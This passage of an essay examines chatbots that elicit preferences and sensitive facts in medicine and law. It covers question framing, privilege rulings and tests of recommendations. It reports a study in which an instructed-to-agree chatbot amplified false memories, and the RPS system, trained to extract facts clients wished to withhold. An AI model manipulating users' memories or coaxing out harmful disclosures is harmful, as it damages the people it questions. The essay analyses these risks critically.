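A question can influence people's choices without making an argument, however. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), when a chatbot presented one college as the status quo in a scenario about jobs, the share of people who chose it rose from 53% to 70%. The same kind of wording made no difference in a scenario about risk. Asking "Would you like to stay on your current treatment?" might have a similar effect.

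Questions can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The misleading questions produced false memories 21.6% of the time in a written survey and 36.4% with a chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on people's answers. People who weren't asked these questions had false memories on 10.8% of the same points.

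A week later, the chatbot group's rate was still 36.8%, while the rate among people who hadn't faced the questions had risen to 20.4%. The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with whatever people said, so the experiment shows how much harm affirmation can do, but not how often ordinary chatbots cause that harm. The researchers also supplied the false premises. A legal interviewer can avoid both false premises and affirmation by asking how the robbers arrived and recording the answer without praise.

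Neutral questioning is harder to define when someone has no preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. In its study, people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the neckline. Those without a settled preference saw further content about the feature, then either stated a preference or said they didn't care. The study counts a written answer at that point as a successfully formed preference, even if the content suggested the answer.

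The sweater study's argument has merit, since refusing to help an undecided patient would leave her to guess. A workable standard is that her decision shouldn't depend on arbitrary features of the interview, such as which option comes first. Developers can test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the interview and comparing their decisions. They should also question some people twice, because group averages can hide individual shifts in opposite directions. This could have happened in GATE's check for changed preferences.

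Such tests need many participants. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a shift from 53% to 70% takes about 130 people per version, and a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600. Developers would also have to give up some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, because they can't test in advance the wording that the model generates for each person.

### Limited and protected disclosure

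Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, train a system to draw out facts people would rather keep to themselves. They built simulated clients from 1,000 Chinese criminal cases and told these clients to withhold facts that would hurt the defendant. The system plays a lawyer and learns which style of question to use next. The styles range from open requests for an account of the day to confrontational questions about gaps in the client's story.

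The reward for each question is the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between what the system knows after question $t$ and the full set of facts. Reducing the distance from 0.40 to 0.30 earns a reward of 0.25, and so does reducing it from 0.04 to 0.03. The researchers chose this formula so that the system keeps learning late in the conversation. But it also means that a secret revealed late in the conversation can earn as much as one revealed early, even if the case doesn't depend on it.

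The trained system scored highest by the end of the conversations. In the more detailed set of cases, always asking open questions came second, so a gentle approach may work nearly as well. The score is an uncertain guide, though, because it averages how closely each extracted statement matches the nearest true fact. An interview that uncovered one fact and missed the rest could score perfectly. The simulated clients also give in when a question is specific enough, whereas a real client might lie or leave.

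Wang and colleagues say that any real use should involve informed consent and leave licensed professionals responsible for decisions. But consent to an interview hardly covers techniques designed to overcome a person's reluctance. It would be safer to reward a system only for facts that could change the decision, and to reduce that reward by the harm that disclosure might do.

That harm can be serious. In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) allowed prosecutors to read approximately 31 documents that recorded Heppner's exchanges with the chatbot Claude. Heppner, an executive accused of fraud, had used Claude to outline his defense and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, didn't apply. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy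 policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and Heppner had used it on his own initiative.

The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into the chatbot, he had given up the privilege for that information. A chatbot that asks "What has your lawyer told you so far?" could therefore harm users by leading them to give up privilege. The opinion leaves open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had directed the client to use the chatbot.

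Some courts have been more protective. The work product doctrine shields material that people prepare for litigation. On the day Rakoff first announced his ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan applied the doctrine to a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, the judge wrote that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons". Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) counts four civil rulings that gave at least partial protection, most of them for people without a lawyer or under a state rule that expressly protects a party's own materials.

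Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* attributes part of the split to the type of case. Federal civil rules protect material prepared by a party, while criminal courts have focused on protecting lawyers' thinking. In June 2026, a Texas court mostly shielded one party's ChatGPT conversations but required some disclosure, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris. The firm represented a party in the case. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* notes that bar ethics opinions also warn lawyers that using public AI tools may waive privilege. A client who types her lowest acceptable settlement into a chatbot therefore can't be sure the other side will never see it.

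Legal protection for health information is uneven too. The US privacy law HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a consumer chatbot that a patient uses on her own, although other privacy laws may. What she writes about her drinking can therefore be better protected in a hospital's system than in an app. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that conversations about health can feel private when they aren't.

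Developers can test a system by giving volunteers a made-up secret that has no bearing on the decision and counting how often the system gets them to reveal it. They can also remove each sensitive question in turn and see whether the decisions get worse. But a system that asks less will sometimes miss a fact that matters. If the chatbot hadn't asked the man with chest pain about alcohol, it might not have considered pancreatitis.

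### A record that people can correct

A system can misunderstand an answer, or understand it and keep using it after the person has changed their mind. Reading the record back gives the person a chance to object, but their approval doesn't prove that the record is right. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately by making choices than by writing a prompt. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the prompt did. Yet when people compared the two methods, they often picked the less accurate one.

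A good record would combine what a person says with what they choose. It could keep their own words next to the system's interpretation and add a few concrete choices as a check. If a client is recorded as caring most about avoiding a hearing, but she turns down a reasonable offer that would avoid one, the system should ask her why before her lawyer relies on the record.

Withdrawal has some basis in law. Patients can generally withdraw consent before a procedure, and EU data-protection law gives people the right to have their personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, deleted. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies of digital consent and reports a recommendation that online systems let patients withdraw consent before the procedure.

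However, a company can't always keep a promise to delete chats. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) advises people to preserve relevant chats once they have a legal duty to do so. Someone in a dispute may therefore be unable to delete a conversation lawfully.

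A safe elicitation system would give each recorded answer an expiry date. After that date, it would stop relying on the answer and ask again, even if it had to keep a copy in an archive. How long an answer stays valid should depend on the decision. The system can keep using a shop owner's preference for a one-page checkout until she complains, but it should check a patient's view of surgery again shortly before the operation.

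Developers can test read-back by putting one mistake into each volunteer's record and counting how many people correct it. They can test withdrawal by having someone retract an answer, then checking whether it still affects later advice, including through summaries and copies in other systems. All this takes people's time, and it would be cruel to ask a seriously ill patient the same painful question every month.

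### Decisions that depend on the answers

A system can conduct a considerate interview, produce an accurate record and still recommend what it would have recommended without the interview. The FETCH referral system often did this with workplace injuries, and some of the medical models in Basu's test may have done it too.

People can't easily notice such failures themselves, especially after a good interview. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants received advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, in scenarios that each listed three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Two of the three recommendations each participant received broke a requirement still visible on the screen.

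| | No questions | After two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance of correct advice was reasonable, because the advice fitted people's preferences better. But acceptance of faulty advice rose nearly as much. The gap between how often people accepted correct and faulty advice was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the questions made people more willing to accept advice but not much better at judging it. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a trust survey would have missed the effect.

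Participants also accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves and, when they said yes, recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the requirement was to have it working within one. People seem to assume that when advice visibly follows one of their answers, the rest of that part is right too.

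A more reliable test is to reverse one answer and rerun the recommendation. Because a language model's output varies, developers also need to know how often the recommendation changes when they only reword the answer. If a patient's recommendation changes in 12 of 20 runs when her answer is reversed, and in 10 of 20 when it is only reworded, her values made little difference.

Professionals have to specify in advance which answers should change the model's advice, since a model that changed its advice in response to everything would be as unsafe as one that never changed it. The hours clinicians or lawyers would need to do this would cost much more than the computing time.

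### A competent and authorized person decides

The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and whether to settle it. They define informed consent as the client's agreement to a course of action after the lawyer has explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. Medical law also generally requires clinicians to explain the risks and alternatives before a patient with capacity decides whether to consent to treatment.

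An elicitation system can help with both parts. Goldschmitt and colleagues found that digital tools can improve patients' understanding of procedures and risks, and that traditional consent forms are often too complex. Eight of the 27 studies they reviewed dealt with AI, and they concluded that AI doesn't yet seem suitable for the consent process without medical oversight. Their search ended in June 2024, so newer models might do better.

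Regulation of the software depends on what it does and who uses it. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect, will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, but generally not chatbots that give legal advice to private clients. In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration makes the same distinction.

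A professional can sign off on a recommendation, as the procedure requires, without making a decision. A doctor who approves one recommendation a minute probably hasn't considered whether each one fits the patient. Developers can check for this by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a simulated caseload and measuring how many the professionals catch. They should also test whether the system acts on instructions from people without authority, such as a patient's son who says she has agreed to surgery, or an employee who asks it to delete customer records.

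Professional review is expensive, and many people who would use a legal chatbot can't afford a lawyer. Rules on unauthorized practice also limit what the chatbot may tell them. A system can still help them prepare for a free consultation, or give them accurate general information so they can decide for themselves. But it shouldn't send a settlement offer just because a user seemed to like the terms.

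### Tests with real and difficult people

The Oxford study of medical chatbots showed that systems can do much worse with real people than in tests without them. But recruiting real people doesn't fully solve the problem if researchers screen out those who would struggle. Zheng and colleagues accepted only people who spoke English as their first language, had completed at least 200 studies and had an approval rate above 99%. They also excluded eight who failed attention checks. This screening is sensible when researchers want clean data, but some patients who use a hospital chatbot will be too distracted to pass an attention check. The oldest participant was 48, which is younger than many people who face a decision about cancer treatment.

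A better test would include people who are tired, in a hurry, frightened, or answering in a second language. Researchers can imitate some of these conditions by interrupting volunteers or giving them a deadline. Evasiveness is harder to imitate, because a volunteer asked to hide an assigned fact faces no consequences for revealing it. She may reveal it more readily than a patient would admit to heavy drinking. With consent, researchers could also compare what patients tell the chatbot with what they later tell a clinician in private.

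Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If no one comes to harm in 300 conversations, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without harm. Early tests with vulnerable people also need clinicians or lawyers on hand to step in. Developers can first use simulated users to find obvious faults, so that fewer people are exposed to them.

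### One consultation

Suppose Tom, who is 61 and drives a bus, has low-risk prostate cancer. His urologist thinks either surgery or regular monitoring would be reasonable. Surgery would remove the cancer but could leave him with erectile problems or incontinence. Monitoring avoids those risks for now but means living with the cancer and having repeated tests. Tom also drinks heavily, and his employer is trying to dismiss him over an incident at work. Before his appointment, he answers a hospital chatbot's questions on a tablet while his wife sits next to him.

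The chatbot begins by asking the patient what worries him about the diagnosis. It then shows him clinicians' prewritten descriptions of monitoring and surgery, in random order and at equal length. It doesn't call monitoring his "current plan", because that might make surgery seem like a departure. When he says he just wants the cancer out, it records this without telling him that many people feel the same.

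Next, the system has to decide whether to ask about alcohol. Suppose the answer would help the surgical team plan an operation, improving the result by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would be of no use if he chooses monitoring. Suppose also that the risk of the answer reaching his employer carries an expected harm to him of 0.02. If there is a 30% chance that he will choose surgery, the expected benefit of asking now is only 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, which is less than the expected harm. If he later chooses surgery, the benefit rises to 0.03, which is greater than the harm, and a clinician should ask him in private. But if his drinking would make surgery dangerous enough to affect his choice, he would need to discuss it before deciding.

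The chatbot reads back its summary, which states that problems with sex wouldn't bother Tom. He approves it because his wife is listening. That evening he gets a private link to the record and withdraws the answer. The system marks the subject as unresolved and, without revealing his earlier answer, tells the urologist to raise it with him alone.

The hospital also checks whether the draft recommendation depends on this answer. The system recommends surgery if sexual problems wouldn't bother him and monitoring if they would, so the urologist can see that she shouldn't rely on the draft until she has asked him. She also checks the draft against his medical records, since a recommendation that matches his wishes could still fail to account for a drug he takes.

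At the appointment, Tom tells her that he and his wife have a good sex life and he'd hate to lose it. She recommends monitoring and explains the risk that the cancer could progress. He agrees, and they set a date to discuss it again. If he had asked for surgery after hearing all this, that would have been his choice, and his wife couldn't have made it for him.

The private link exists only because the hospital tested the chatbot with men whose partners were in the room. A simulated patient with fixed preferences would have given the same answer whether or not anyone was listening.

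### Where the requirements conflict

The conflict between privacy and accuracy is often harder to resolve than in Tom's case. The system could postpone asking him about alcohol because the answer mattered for only one option and a clinician could ask later. When someone arrives with chest pain, there is no time to postpone sensitive questions, and a system that avoided them could miss the cause. For a legal client, it may be safest for the chatbot to explain which facts matter and tell her to save her answers for a lawyer, but this doesn't help someone who has no lawyer.

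Informed consent is also in tension with the requirement not to steer. Tom needs to know a lot about surgery and monitoring, yet the persuasion experiments suggest that a long stream of claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true. Fixed descriptions reduce this risk but can't cover every question he has. If he asks how soon he could drive again after surgery, the chatbot should answer, but it may then tell him much more about surgery than about monitoring. The urologist would need to see which subjects the chatbot covered.

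To check whether a decision depended on someone's answers, an auditor needs a record of those answers, even if the person would rather have them deleted. The hospital needs some record of why it treated Tom as it did, but his employer's lawyers might try to obtain it. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the final reasons and delete the rest of the conversation, unless it has a legal duty to preserve it. An auditor would then have less evidence for judging whether the chatbot had steered Tom.

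Even good safeguards can make people less careful. Tom might read his summary less closely because the chatbot seemed to understand him, and his urologist might skip the subject of sex because the record is marked "confirmed by patient". She could avoid this by asking him to explain his choice in his own words before she looks at the summary, but that would take up a few minutes of the time the chatbot was supposed to save her.
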